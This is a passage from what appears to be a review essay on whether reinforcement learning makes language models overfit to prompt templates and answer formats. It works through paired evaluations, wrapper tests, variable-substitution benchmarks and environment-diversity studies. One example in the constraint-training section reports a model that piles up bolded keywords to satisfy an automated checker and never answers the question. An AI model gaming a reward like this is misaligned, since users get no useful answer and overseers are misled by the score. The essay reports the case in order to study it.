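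Neither of these results is template collapse, because a model can have only two ways of solving each problem and still use different ones for different problems. Zhang and colleagues did find that the wording of answers became less varied across all 300 problems taken together, but by the identity above, the lower variety within each problem could be enough to explain that. They trained without a drift penalty, so this kind of narrowing can occur without one.

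The narrowing was stronger on training problems than on new ones. At step 50, Zhang and colleagues counted almost equal numbers of repeated sequences of algebra and logic on the two sets. After 200 steps, they counted 4,673 on training problems and 3,476 on new ones. The answers fell into at most two groups for 45% of the training problems and 22% of the new ones.

They turned this difference into a test for whether a model had trained on a given problem. The test samples 32 answers from the model, counts the edits separating each answer from the one most like it, and averages the ten smallest counts. A low average suggests that the problem was in the training set. Given one training problem and one new problem, the test identifies the training problem 70% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Rewording the training problems barely affected this rate, which went from 72%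 to 71% on one model.

For several of the models, the new problems came from different sources, such as recent competitions, and harder problems might produce more varied answers anyway. But the test also worked on Knights and Knaves, where the new puzzles shared the training puzzles' template. It ranked the puzzles correctly 80% of the time for one model and 68% for another. The extra rigidity on the training puzzles must therefore come from practice on those particular puzzles, which is closer to memorisation than to template overfitting. Answers to the new mathematics problems also became more rigid as training went on. A shared format might contribute to that, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this by varying the format of the training data.

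## Tests that change the format and measure again

The most direct way to test whether a model depends on a format is to give it the same problems in another format and compare the scores. This requires running the model but not seeing its training data or token probabilities. But a lower score in the new format is not enough to show that reinforcement learning caused the difference, and some of the most striking results lack the comparison needed to establish this.

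### Five things to change

Take the Countdown problem of making 94 from 4, 6 and 25. A tester can change five things about it.

| What changes | Example | What a lower score suggests | What else could lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Three cards show 25, 4 and 6, and the player must combine them to make 94 | The model depends on the usual phrasing | The new wording is unclear |
| Values | Make 33 from 3, 5 and 6 | The model had memorised answers | The new numbers are harder |
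| Answer format | Write each operation on its own line | The model has a fixed way of answering | The checker cannot read the answer |
| Wrapper | Leave out the request to reason inside tags | The model depends on the text around the problem | The model never did well with the new wrapper |
| Rules | Subtraction comes before multiplication, so the answer needs brackets: (4 × 25) − 6 | The model applies the rule it already knows | The altered problem is harder |

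Rewording a problem comes closest to testing format alone, because the underlying problem and its answer stay the same. Changing the values keeps the template intact, so it is better for detecting memorised answers. Altering a rule, as Xie and colleagues did in their puzzles with lying knights, changes the correct answer, so it tests instruction following as much as format. For an agent, one can also vary the syntax of its tool calls.

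### Why the untrained model needs the same test

Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of problems before training and 80% after it. On reworded versions of the same problems, it solves 58% before and 66% after.

| | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 60 | 80 | 20 |
| New wording | 58 | 66 | 8 |
| Gap | 2 | 14 | 12 |

*Invented scores, in percent.*

The gap between the original and new wording grew by 12 points, so 12 of the 20 points gained depend on the wording. The model also improved by eight points on the new wording, so training did no harm here.

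Someone who tested only the trained model would see a 14-point gap and might attribute all of it to training, which would be a small mistake here. But if the untrained model had scored 46% on the new wording, the gap would already have been 14 points before training, and training would not have caused any of it.

In *PromptRL*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested image generators on GenEval, which measures whether pictures match their prompts, and tested them again after a language model had paraphrased the prompts. Paraphrasing raised the score of Stable Diffusion 3, without reinforcement learning, from 0.58 to 0.63, but lowered the scores of two generators trained by reinforcement learning, from 0.92 to 0.81 and from 0.88 to 0.77. The first of these two outscored Stable Diffusion 3 by 0.34 on the original prompts and by 0.18 on the paraphrased ones. If Stable Diffusion 3 is a fair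 stand-in for the model that generator was trained from, about half of the gain from reinforcement learning carried over to the paraphrased prompts.

A language model should be compared with its checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning, because earlier stages of training can also create a dependence on format. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) added LaTeX markup to mathematics questions without changing their meaning. Tulu 3 then used the Python library sympy 50% more often, although it had no such tool to call, and its accuracy fell. Tests of successive checkpoints traced this behavior to supervised fine-tuning. It persisted through the later RLVR stage, so researchers who tested only the finished model could have blamed the wrong stage.

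The comparison should also be paired, with every problem appearing in both formats. Suppose the trained model in the invented example solves 160 of 200 problems in the original wording and 132 in the new one, a gap of 14 percentage points. If the formats used two separate sets of 200 problems, chance would typically shift the gap by about 4.4 points. If they used the same problems, and the model solved 34 only in the original wording and 6 only in the new one, chance would typically shift it by 3.0 points. The growth of the gap should also be measured on paired problems, by calculating how much the gap changed for each problem and then averaging over problems.

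### Telling unread answers from wrong ones

A new format often leads to answers that the checker was not built to read, which can change scores greatly even on standard tests. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a model's score on MATH-500 rose from 13% to 65% after supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, although neither stage used problems from that test. The paper attributes part of the gain to formatting, because the original model mostly ignored the required answer format. On GSM8K, where the original model already used the right format, the score rose only from 83% to 88%.

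One remedy is to report several measures, as *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) does with strict accuracy, lenient accuracy and the share of answers with the required tags. Over 2,000 further training steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy also reached 40.8%, and 98.3% of answers had the tags. The two accuracies were equal by the end, so missing tags did not cause the remaining errors.

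Leaving out the unreadable responses can also mislead. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to produce random numbers, then asked them to write medical multiple-choice questions with the correct answer spread evenly over the four positions. They measured the distance from an even spread, where 0 is perfectly even. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored 0.166 before fine-tuning, and a program could read all its questions. After one version of the fine-tuning, the distance improved to 0.061 for readable questions, but only 21% were readable. Counting the unreadable ones as failures raised the distance to 0.788.

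After Li and colleagues trained their base model on programming, its answers to other tasks became inconsistent in format, and the checker often failed to extract them. Formatting may therefore explain part of the drop in the model's MATH500 score.

A model may also still be able to find the right answer but do so less often. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examines 29 GSM8K problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards when it always chose the most probable next token. With 64 random samples per problem, the model solved all 29 even before training. Repeated sampling could also show whether a skill that seems missing in a new format is gone or only less likely to appear.

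### The wrapper comparison

In the best-known test of changing the prompt template, Li and colleagues trained their base and instruct models on Knights and Knaves puzzles with DeepSeek's template, then tested them with that template, the usual one for Qwen models and a blank one.

| Model | Wrapper in the test | MATH500 | Countdown | Knights and Knaves | ZebraLogic | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
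| Base | DeepSeek (as in training) | 68.40 | 19.36 | 94.29 | 30.69 | 60.37 | 51.80 |
| Base | Qwen | 69.20 | 20.79 | 94.00 | 0.56 | 63.78 | 64.40 |
| Base | Blank | 72.80 | 0.00 | 31.29 | 16.18 | 60.98 | 3.00 |
| Instruct | DeepSeek (as in training) | 73.20 | 33.95 | 99.14 | 17.91 | 74.39 | 62.80 |
| Instruct | Qwen | 1.80 | 0.29 | 62.71 | 9.84 | 32.93 | 42.60 |
| Instruct | Blank | 3.20 | 0.63 | 41.57 | 21.22 | 51.22 | 1.60 |

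*Scores in percent, after training.*

Li and colleagues conclude that it is critical to test a model with the same wrapper used in training. Both models did best on average that way. The largest drop was in the instruct model's MATH500 score, which fell from 73.20% to 1.80% with the Qwen wrapper.

That drop is probably not a loss of mathematical ability. With the same Qwen wrapper, the instruct model still solved 62.71% of the Knights and Knaves puzzles and a third of the HumanEval tasks. The Qwen wrapper specifies a boxed final answer, but the model was trained to put it between answer tags. If the model kept using the tags and the checker accepted only boxed answers, almost every answer would count as wrong. Reading a few dozen of the saved outputs would show whether this happened.

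The base model did not always score best with the wrapper it had trained on. Its MATH500 score was lowest with that wrapper and highest with the blank one. On MBPP, the Qwen wrapper beat the training wrapper by almost 13 points. But on ZebraLogic, the Qwen wrapper reduced the model's score from 30.69% to 0.56%, about where it was before training, so unreadable answers are again a likely cause.

The comparison does not include the untrained models' scores with each wrapper, so it cannot show how much of any gap comes from training. Liu and colleagues found that wrappers can make a big difference to untrained models too. For the instruct model, the missing scores would probably strengthen the case that training caused the gap, since such models normally use the Qwen wrapper and it presumably worked well before training. Testing the two original models with all three wrappers would provide these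 scores without any further training.

### New numbers in familiar problems

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) guards against leaked answers by replacing the constants in competition problems with variables and drawing new values for them. One problem asks for the area of the region where ||x| − 1| + ||y| − 1| ≤ 1. The new version replaces each 1 with *a*, so the correct answer becomes a formula in *a*. The paper uses up to five variants of each problem and calculates two scores. The loose score is the average accuracy over all variants, and the strict score counts a problem only if the model solves every variant.

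| Model | Original AMC 2023 | New values, loose | New values, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (untrained) | 36.9 | 22.7 | 2.0 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 | 54.4 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (untrained) | 33.4 | 27.4 | 3.1 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 | 85.7 | 69.8 |
| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7 | 73.9 | 51.5 |

*Scores in percent. "Untrained" means before reinforcement learning.*

Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score and report that 7-billion-parameter models lost 47.9% of their original score on average. They take this as a sign that reinforcement learning overfits to particular numbers. But a strict score is lower than an ordinary one even for a model whose accuracy doesn't depend on the numbers. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each variant, and the results are independent, it has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of solving all five. The 47.9% average also covers six models, including the untrained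 one, which lost 94.5%. The five trained models lost an average of 38.5% by the strict score and 10.5% by the loose one.

The loose scores give little evidence that reinforcement learning made the models more dependent on the original numbers. Liu and colleagues trained Oat-Zero from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, so the two models can be compared as before and after training. Oat-Zero scored 28.7 points higher on the original problems and 31.7 points higher on the new values, which narrowed the gap from 14.2 to 11.2 points. That change is well within the variation that Yao and colleagues report between repeated samples. DAPO gained 58.9 points on the original problems and 58.3 on the new values. SRPO is the exception, with a gap 6.8 points wider than the untrained model's, but repeated sampling alone would typically shift that figure by about 7 points.

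The untrained models scored lower on new values, perhaps because they had memorised some answers or because the new numbers lead to harder calculations than the numbers the competition's designers chose. In either case, most of the gap was there before reinforcement learning.

*Adaptive Problem Generation via Symbolic Representations* (2026) reports scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on GSM-Symbolic, which generates variants of the same problems. After PPO training on the study's original problems, a 3-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score rose from 85.37% to 87.04%, while its GSM-Symbolic score rose from 80.80% to 85.04%. The gap between the two scores narrowed from 4.57 points to 2.00.

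A gap can narrow simply because scores near 100% have less room to rise, so it helps to compare the share of errors that training removed. That share was 11% on the original problems and 22% on the variants, so the model's gain carried over by this measure too. The paper gives a comparable row for GRPO, but its scores all match the untrained model's, so either the training changed nothing or the row is a mistake. Neither this test nor *VAR-MATH* changed how the answer was requested, so neither shows whether the models had overfitted to that.

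### Training on the test questions

A benchmark's own test set can miss template overfitting, because its questions usually have the same format as the training questions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, examined how much such test sets can reveal. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then tested both on the test questions. Their Oracle Performance Gap is

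(score after training on the test set − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test set

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training set | Trained on test set | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05% |
| GSM8K | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16% |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53% |

*Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with GRPO.*

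With reinforcement learning, training on the test questions themselves gave almost no advantage. The result was similar with another algorithm, with a Llama model and on three other kinds of question. By contrast, with supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, a model trained on the MATH training set scored 42.0% and one trained on the test set scored 64.2%, a relative gap of 34.6%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can no longer distinguish real generalisation from fitting the benchmark. A small gap would also appear if reinforcement learning taught skills that apply equally to both sets, so it is not in itself a sign of failure. It suggests that the models memorised few individual answers during their five passes. But it doesn't show whether they depend on the format, because a model that could only solve problems worded like MATH problems would have the same near-zero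 gap.

The researchers then tried three harder tests. In the first, they sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each level. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the easiest level scored 52% on the hardest problems, compared with 64% for the one trained on the hardest level. Chen and colleagues present this as evidence that training on easy problems does not carry over to hard ones.

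But the 64% comes from problems that the second model had trained on, and the untrained model also scored 52%. On separate test questions, the two models scored 50.0% and 52.5%, a difference of one question out of 40. Results for the smaller, 3-billion-parameter model fit the claim better. On the hardest test questions, it scored 22.5% before training, 32.5% after training on easy problems and 47.5% after training on hard ones, though the easy problems still seem to have helped. The researchers also used these test questions to choose which checkpoint to report, which tends to inflate the scores of all the trained models.

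The second test varied how far the test problems were from the training data. Chen and colleagues used a sentence encoder to place almost 45,000 problems in a space where similar problems are close together. They trained on 2,000 problems from the middle of one cluster and tested on groups of 80 problems at increasing distances.

| Change from the untrained model | Closest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
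|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| 7-billion-parameter model | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

*Accuracy, in percentage points.*

This test has the untrained control that the wrapper comparison lacks, and the gains shrink steadily with distance in both models. The evidence of harm is much weaker because, with 80 problems, the losses in the farthest group amount to two or three problems. Both models were also tested on the same problems, so an unlucky choice of problems could have affected both results. Problems far apart in this space differ in subject as well as wording, so the test cannot distinguish dependence on format from lack of practice in the subject.

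### Following an altered rule

In their third test, Chen and colleagues had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro replace a familiar rule in each problem with a false one. One problem defined the number of divisors using a sum instead of the usual product. Since 12 is 2² × 3, the altered rule gives (2 + 1) + (1 + 1) = 5, while the real rule gives (2 + 1) × (1 + 1) = 6. The trained model factored 12 correctly but answered 6. Another problem put subtraction before multiplication, but the model kept to the normal order.

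The larger model's score fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Faulty problems can explain only a little of this drop, because three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 93% of them unambiguous and 95% solvable.

Chen and colleagues call one of these examples definitive evidence that the model recites what it knows instead of reasoning. The example does show that the model failed to follow the stated rule. But they tested only models that had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the scores cannot show whether that training made the failure more common. A model will have used the normal order of operations many times in pretraining, and it might well make the same mistake before reinforcement learning. The two scores also come from unmatched sets, because the researchers altered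 only some of the ordinary problems. Some of the altered problems may be harder to calculate as well.

A better test would give the model each altered problem and its original, both before and after training, and sort the wrong answers by type. If training made the model give the ordinary rule's answer to altered problems more often, that would point to a stronger habit of applying that rule. If other errors became more common, the altered calculations might be too hard.

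### Training on one prompt without depending on it

Some tests of new prompts have found almost no dependence on the prompt used in training. In *Optimizing RAG Rerankers with LLM Feedback via Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker, a small model that picks out the most useful documents for a language model to use in answering a question. They based the reward on the quality of the language model's answer and kept that model's prompt the same throughout training.

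The researchers then tried two other prompts that changed the instructions, the labels on the documents and, in one case, the position of the question. They also tested the untrained reranker with each prompt.

| Prompt | Untrained reranker | Trained reranker | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training prompt | 28.24 | 30.03 | 1.79 |
| First new prompt | 28.39 | 29.89 | 1.50 |
| Second new prompt | 29.40 | 31.07 | 1.67 |

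*Share of HotpotQA questions with an exactly correct answer, in percent.*

Nearly all of the gain carried over to the new prompt. With the training prompt, a paired test on individual questions found a significant improvement in a related measure of answer quality. But changing the prompt is a weaker test of template overfitting than it appears, because only the language model reads the prompt. The reranker scores each document against the question, and that input stayed the same. The results therefore show that the reranker's choices work with more than one prompt, but they don't show that it can handle a change in its own input.

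Baldelli and colleagues fine-tuned 12 models with a single prompt that asks for one random number from a given distribution, such as a Gaussian. They tested the models before and after training on that prompt and three new versions of it: one with the parameters in a structured data format, one with an irrelevant sentence about the weather, and one phrased as a polite question. For all 12 models, the worst result after training was better than the best result before it. Qwen3-14B, for example, scored between 2.96 and 4.50 across the four versions before training and between 0.33 and 0.36 after, on a measure where 0 means that the model's probabilities are exactly right.

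The study used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning, so it is only indirect evidence about RLVR. The changes were also mild, and every version required a bare number as the answer. Still, the study shows that a model can train on one fixed prompt without becoming dependent on its exact wording.

The same models got worse at arithmetic. After one version of the training, their average estimated score on GSM8K fell from 0.494 to 0.321 with a strict checker, and from 0.645 to 0.529 with a checker that accepts the final number anywhere in the answer. About two-thirds of the loss remained when the answer's position no longer mattered. Testing new wordings of the training task would have missed this decline.

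## Experiments that vary how many templates or task types are trained on

If training on one template makes a model depend on it, training on four should make it less dependent, and training on sixteen less still. A steady change like this, called a dose-response relationship, is better evidence of a cause than a single comparison. But in most of these experiments, something else changes along with the number of templates, so the effect can't be attributed to the number of templates alone.

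### Counting templates in instruction following

IFEval, a popular test of instruction following, has 25 templates. Each is a constraint that a short program can check, such as a limit on the number of sentences, with a blank for the number. Many models score above 80% on IFEval.

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, wrote 58 new templates for a test called IFBench and another 29 for training. One IFBench template requires the response to contain two statements for every question. Leading models at the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50% on IFBench. The researchers concluded that most models had overfitted to the 25 templates in IFEval.

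The gap between the two tests is weak evidence for this, because the researchers chose the new constraints to be challenging. Keeping sentences in a 2:1 ratio takes more planning than staying under a limit, so a model trained on neither would probably also do worse on the ratio. The gap has since narrowed. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0% on IFEval in June 2026 and lists it at 76.5% on IFBench. Newer models may handle unfamiliar constraints better, or their developers may have started training on constraints like those in IFBench.

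Pyatkin and colleagues used GRPO to train an eight-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3 on ordinary requests with constraints attached. The constraints came from the IFEval templates and 29 templates of their own. The model had already gone through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, but not yet through RLVR.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
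|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
| Released Tulu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 | 68.2 |
| After training on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

*Scores in percent. In AlpacaEval 2, a language model judges replies to open-ended requests. MMLU tests general knowledge.*

Training removed 59% of the Tulu model's errors on IFEval and 26% of its errors on IFBench. By this measure, the model improved on constraints it had never practised, but less than half as much as on IFEval. The paper's introduction gives the improvement as 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench, but 82.4 and 28.9 are the scores of the released Tulu 3, which was not the starting point. The 45.9 matches a Qwen model's score in the paper's tables, where the Tulu model has 44.6.

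Another of their experiments suggests that some gains are limited to the practised templates. They trained the same starting model on the same prompts with either DPO or GRPO. The GRPO model scored ten points higher on IFEval (89.7% against 79.7%) but only about one point higher on IFBench (30.6% against 29.3%), which tests new constraints. IFBench has 300 prompts, so a one-point difference could easily be chance. This is mild template overfitting, since nearly all of GRPO's advantage failed to carry over. The final model in the table did much better on the new constraints, so this is not a fixed limit of GRPO.

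### More templates, more constraints and wider ranges

Pyatkin and colleagues trained models on their own 29 templates plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 from IFEval. The IFEval score was highest with all 25, as expected, because each added template meant the model had practised more of the test. IFBench is a better measure of the effect of variety because its templates were new to every model. The number of IFEval templates made less difference to the IFBench score.

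Variety may still matter, because even the smallest set had 34 templates. In Lu and colleagues' averaging argument, the independent template-specific part of an update is divided by the square root of the number of templates. It would be 17% of its single-template size with 34 templates and 14% with 54, so the extra templates would have helped little. Runs with one, two or four templates would have been a much better test.

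In other runs, the researchers varied the maximum number of constraints per prompt from one to six. Models trained with more constraints per prompt generally did better on both IFEval and IFBench. Training with up to five or six helped even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts at most two. The number of templates stayed the same, but 54 templates can form 1,431 pairs and 24,804 triples, including contradictory ones.

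The extra constraints also gave GRPO more to learn from, because the reward adds up the constraints that an answer satisfies. Suppose a model satisfies any one constraint 90% of the time. With one constraint per prompt, all 16 rollouts would be correct about 19% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those groups because their rewards are equal. With six constraints, a group of 16 perfect rollouts would almost never occur. The improvement may therefore come more from the reward than from the variety of combinations.

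A third set of runs kept the templates and changed the numbers in them. For example, a model might train on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Models trained on ranges that did not overlap with the test's consistently did worse on IFEval than models trained on the test's own ranges. Models trained on wider ranges that included the test's did about as well as those trained on the test's own ranges, and often better.

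This looks like overfitting to particular values, but the ranges also differ in difficulty. Most answers are under 30 sentences anyway, so a model trained on such limits has little to learn, whereas a limit of three sentences forces it to shorten its answers. A fairer comparison would use two separate ranges that are equally hard for the untrained model.

Pyatkin and colleagues also removed whole categories of constraint from the training set. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score the most, while removing constraints on capital letters or checkable formats barely affected it. The model may have learned the last two categories from other constraints, but it also had less room to improve on them. Before training, it already scored 82.9% on capital letters and 94.2% on formats, compared with 79.3% on keywords and 68.6% on length.

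Factors other than the number of templates also affect how well a model handles new ones. One study compared training from a base model with training from an instruct model in three model families. The base models wrote out their reasoning first and could give much longer answers.

| Family | IFEval, from base | IFEval, from instruct | IFBench, from base | IFBench, from instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
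| Llama 3.1 | 88.2 | 92.2 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 | 87.8 | 89.1 | 53.7 | 45.9 |
| OLMo 2 | 70.4 | 74.5 | 46.6 | 44.6 |

*Scores in percent after training on constraints. The Llama instruct model is the Tulu 3 version above.*

In every family, the model trained from the base version did worse on the training templates and better on new templates. Reasoning before answering may help a model plan for an unfamiliar constraint. If so, the same training set can lead to different amounts of transfer.

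### What training on constraints cost

Training on constraints lowered the Tulu model's AlpacaEval 2 score by 12 points, while its scores in mathematics and general knowledge fell by one or two. An example in the paper suggests why. The prompt asks by how much a flower shop should cut its prices to maximise profit, and requires certain keywords, at least 972 words and at least six highlighted phrases. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and never solved the problem. The checker tested only the constraints, so this answer could earn a high reward.

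More templates of the same kind would not remove this problem, because none of them rewards a useful answer. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that scores the whole reply. If a reply satisfied at least one constraint, it earned an extra point when the reward model's score was above 7 and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6%, but the scores on IFEval and IFBench fell to 86.1% and 30%. The gain on IFBench shrank from 19 points to less than five, though they describe the loss in instruction following as slight. This run used half as many rollouts per prompt and the result comes from step 1,100, so the added reward may not be the only cause of the loss.

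### From one environment to hundreds

Zeng and colleagues tested a much wider range of training environment counts, including a single environment, which the instruction-following runs did not test. Accuracy on 50 unseen environments rose with each increase in the number of training environments for all four starting models: a base model, one that had learned to reason by imitation, and two that had already been through reinforcement learning.

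The amount of training cannot explain the improvement, because all the runs used the same settings, with 128 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem. After 400 steps, for example, each model would have trained on 51,200 problems, whether they were all multiplications from one environment or about 200 from each of 256 environments.

But the larger sets also covered more skills. The set of four added division, sorting and a number game to multiplication. The set of 16 added shortest paths, logical formulas and convex polygons, among others. The test included spanning trees, topological sorting and several kinds of puzzle. A model trained only on multiplication would lack relevant experience for most of the test, even if the wording of its training problems had no effect on it.

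The largest set also contained close relatives of some test environments. Judging by their names, the task in one training environment is to find an expression that equals a target, as in Countdown, and the task in a test environment is to find one that comes close. There are similar pairs for skyscraper puzzles, subset sums and matching graphs. The more environments a training set has, the more likely it is to include such a relative. Measuring the improvement again without these test environments would show how much of it depends on them.

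Zeng and colleagues used only one set of environments of each size, so the shape of the curve also depends on which environments they chose. A single logic-puzzle environment might have produced better results than multiplication did. The 7-billion-parameter base model trained on every environment inside the same prompt wrapper, a variant of DeepSeek's, so it did not need variety in this part of the format to improve.

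Difficulty also changes with the number of environments. In this method, a program makes an environment's problems harder once the model solves at least 90% of those at the current top level. After 400 steps on 256 environments, the top levels ranged from 0 to 12. The researchers then trained models on the same environments with a fixed difficulty range of 0 to 20, which covers all of those levels, and the models did consistently worse. The task types were the same in both cases, so performance on new tasks depends on difficulty as well as variety.

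New kinds of task also helped a small model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Another 1,100 hours on 400 new environments raised its average score across six benchmarks by 3.37 points. Training for 3,600 more hours on its old training set instead raised the average by only 0.49 points. The old set was already broad, with 136,000 problems from mathematics, programming, logic, science and instruction following, so the environments may have helped because they were new to the model rather than because there were many of them.

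### Replacing environments once progress stops

*SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) also argues that harder problems from one generator cannot replace variety. It uses a language model to turn competition programming problems into 2,739 environments. Each has a fixed problem description and a generator of new inputs, and the model being trained must work out the answer itself instead of writing a program.

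The model trains on 64 environments at a time. After each step, a program adjusts the difficulty of each one by

β × (accuracy − target accuracy)

where β sets how fast difficulty changes. An environment leaves the active set if its difficulty has shown no upward trend over the last ten steps, if the model has failed every problem for five steps in a row, or if it has stayed at maximum difficulty for five steps. A randomly chosen environment takes its place. The old one returns to the pool, since the model might make progress on it later.

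Results were worse without the replacement rule, when the model drew its problems at random from all the environments instead of concentrating on 64. The model trained without the rule saw more variety from step to step, so its worse results don't show that variety helps. Xu and colleagues attribute them to random jumping between tasks, which they say prevents sustained progress on any one task. Testing whether replacement prevents overfitting would require comparing it with training on 64 environments that never change.

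They also trained on nested sets of 8, 64, 512 and 2,739 environments, and average performance on five outside benchmarks rose with the number of environments.

| Training data | 1.7B, average | 1.7B, BBEH | 4B, average | 4B, BBEH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.74 | 3.26 | 35.91 | 8.10 |
| 7,500 MATH problems | 38.89 | 6.08 | 52.04 | 10.00 |
| DeepMath, about 103,000 problems | 39.07 | 9.56 | 51.08 | 12.82 |
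| Zeng and colleagues' environments | 37.80 | 11.30 | 53.52 | 16.52 |
| Xu and colleagues' environments | 40.18 | 11.74 | 54.25 | 14.56 |

*Scores in percent for Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The average covers five benchmarks, three of them in mathematics. BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks of many kinds.*

Training on 7,500 mathematics problems was enough for most of the average gain. It raised the 4-billion-parameter model's average by 16.1 points, compared with 18.3 for Xu and colleagues' environments. The smaller model did slightly worse with Zeng and colleagues' environments than with either mathematics set. The advantage of varied tasks is clearest on BBEH, where both models scored higher after training on either collection of environments than on either mathematics set.

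The differences in the average are also small compared with the effect of other choices. Xu and colleagues tried five settings for how quickly environments left the active set, and the smaller model's average ranged from 38.12% to 40.18%. The table shows the highest of the five averages, and two of the others were below the 39.07% from DeepMath.

### Four tasks built from programs

Sancaktar, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data*, compared one environment with four while keeping the number of problems the same. All four environments are about short programs. Take a function that doubles a number and adds 1:

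- In induction, the model gets a description and examples, such as 1 giving 3 and 4 giving 9, and writes the function.
- In deduction, it gets the function and the input 4, and predicts the output, 9.
- In abduction, it gets the function and the output 9, and finds an input that produces it.
- In fuzzing, it gets the function and a test of it, and finds a valid input for which the test fails.

One Qwen3-8B base model was trained on 20,000 induction problems, and another on 5,000 problems of each kind. The mixed model did significantly better than the induction-only model on two mathematics benchmarks. On LiveCodeBench, a programming test, it was slightly less likely to solve a problem in one attempt but more likely to solve it at least once in ten attempts. The induction-only model improved on easy programming problems at the expense of medium ones, a tradeoff the mixed model did not show.

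This comparison comes closer than the others to isolating the effect of format, because the four tasks use similar material. But tracing a program by hand to predict its output is a different skill from writing one, and more like doing mathematics. Another result in the paper suggests that the skill mattered more than the format. When the researchers added 20,000 induction problems to 25,000 programming contest problems, Qwen3-8B trained on two formats, both of which required writing programs. Its programming improved, but its mathematics scores stayed about the same or got slightly worse. For this model, mathematics improved only when the new tasks required something other than writing programs. But adding induction problems improved mathematics for a Llama model and a larger Qwen model, so the evidence is mixed.

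Increasing the number of contest problems from 25,000 to 81,000 did little, and scores still levelled off early. Adding 20,000 synthetic problems to the original 25,000 gave better results than the 81,000 contest problems on most programming measures, within the same training budget. This agrees with Zeng and colleagues' finding that the kind of problem matters more than the number.

Difficulty could again explain part of the difference between one environment and four. In separate runs on 3,036 easy, medium or hard problems, Sancaktar and colleagues found that medium ones gave the best balance of fast learning and good results on other tasks. They matched difficulty when they compared two sources of synthetic problems, but do not report doing so for the four environments. If deduction problems were closer to medium difficulty than induction problems, a mixture would have an advantage unrelated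 to its variety.

### Mixing mathematics, programming and puzzles

Li and colleagues varied how many whole domains they used for training. They trained their base model on mathematics (general problems and Countdown), programming, and puzzles (Knights and Knaves, and logic grids), separately and in every combination.

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Puzzles | All seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
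| None | 22.48 | 67.46 | 9.07 | 31.50 |
| Mathematics | 47.48 | 64.23 | 22.42 | 45.11 |
| Programming | 19.17 | 73.95 | 22.55 | 35.78 |
| Puzzles | 29.47 | 71.35 | 61.98 | 50.72 |
| Mathematics and puzzles | 49.72 | 44.90 | 49.78 | 48.36 |
| Mathematics and programming | 47.22 | 75.06 | 25.34 | 48.92 |
| Puzzles and programming | 32.06 | 74.88 | 55.15 | 50.89 |
| All three | 49.75 | 73.63 | 49.73 | 56.57 |

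*Average scores in percent.*

Training on all three domains gave the best overall average, 56.57%, but that model had trained on every domain in the test, so the result is not evidence of better transfer. Most of its lead over the model trained on puzzles and programming comes from Countdown, a task in its training data, where it scored 52.33% against the other model's 22.25%.

The runs that left out a domain are a better test of transfer. Training on both of the other domains gave a higher score in mathematics than training on either alone, and the same was true for puzzles. In programming, the score was 64.23% after training on mathematics and 71.35% after training on puzzles, but 44.90% after training on both, which is 22.56 points below the untrained model. Adding a second domain to the training data therefore does not always protect performance in domains left out of training.

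The entire fall in programming came from HumanEval, where the score dropped from 70.12% to 25.00%, while the MBPP score stayed at 64.80%. The prompts may explain the difference, because Li and colleagues put three solved examples in each MBPP prompt and none in the HumanEval prompts. The model may have got used to presenting answers as it did for mathematics and puzzles, and so done badly only when it had no example to copy. If it had forgotten how to program, its MBPP score should have fallen too. Adding three solved examples to the HumanEval prompts would test this explanation without any new training.

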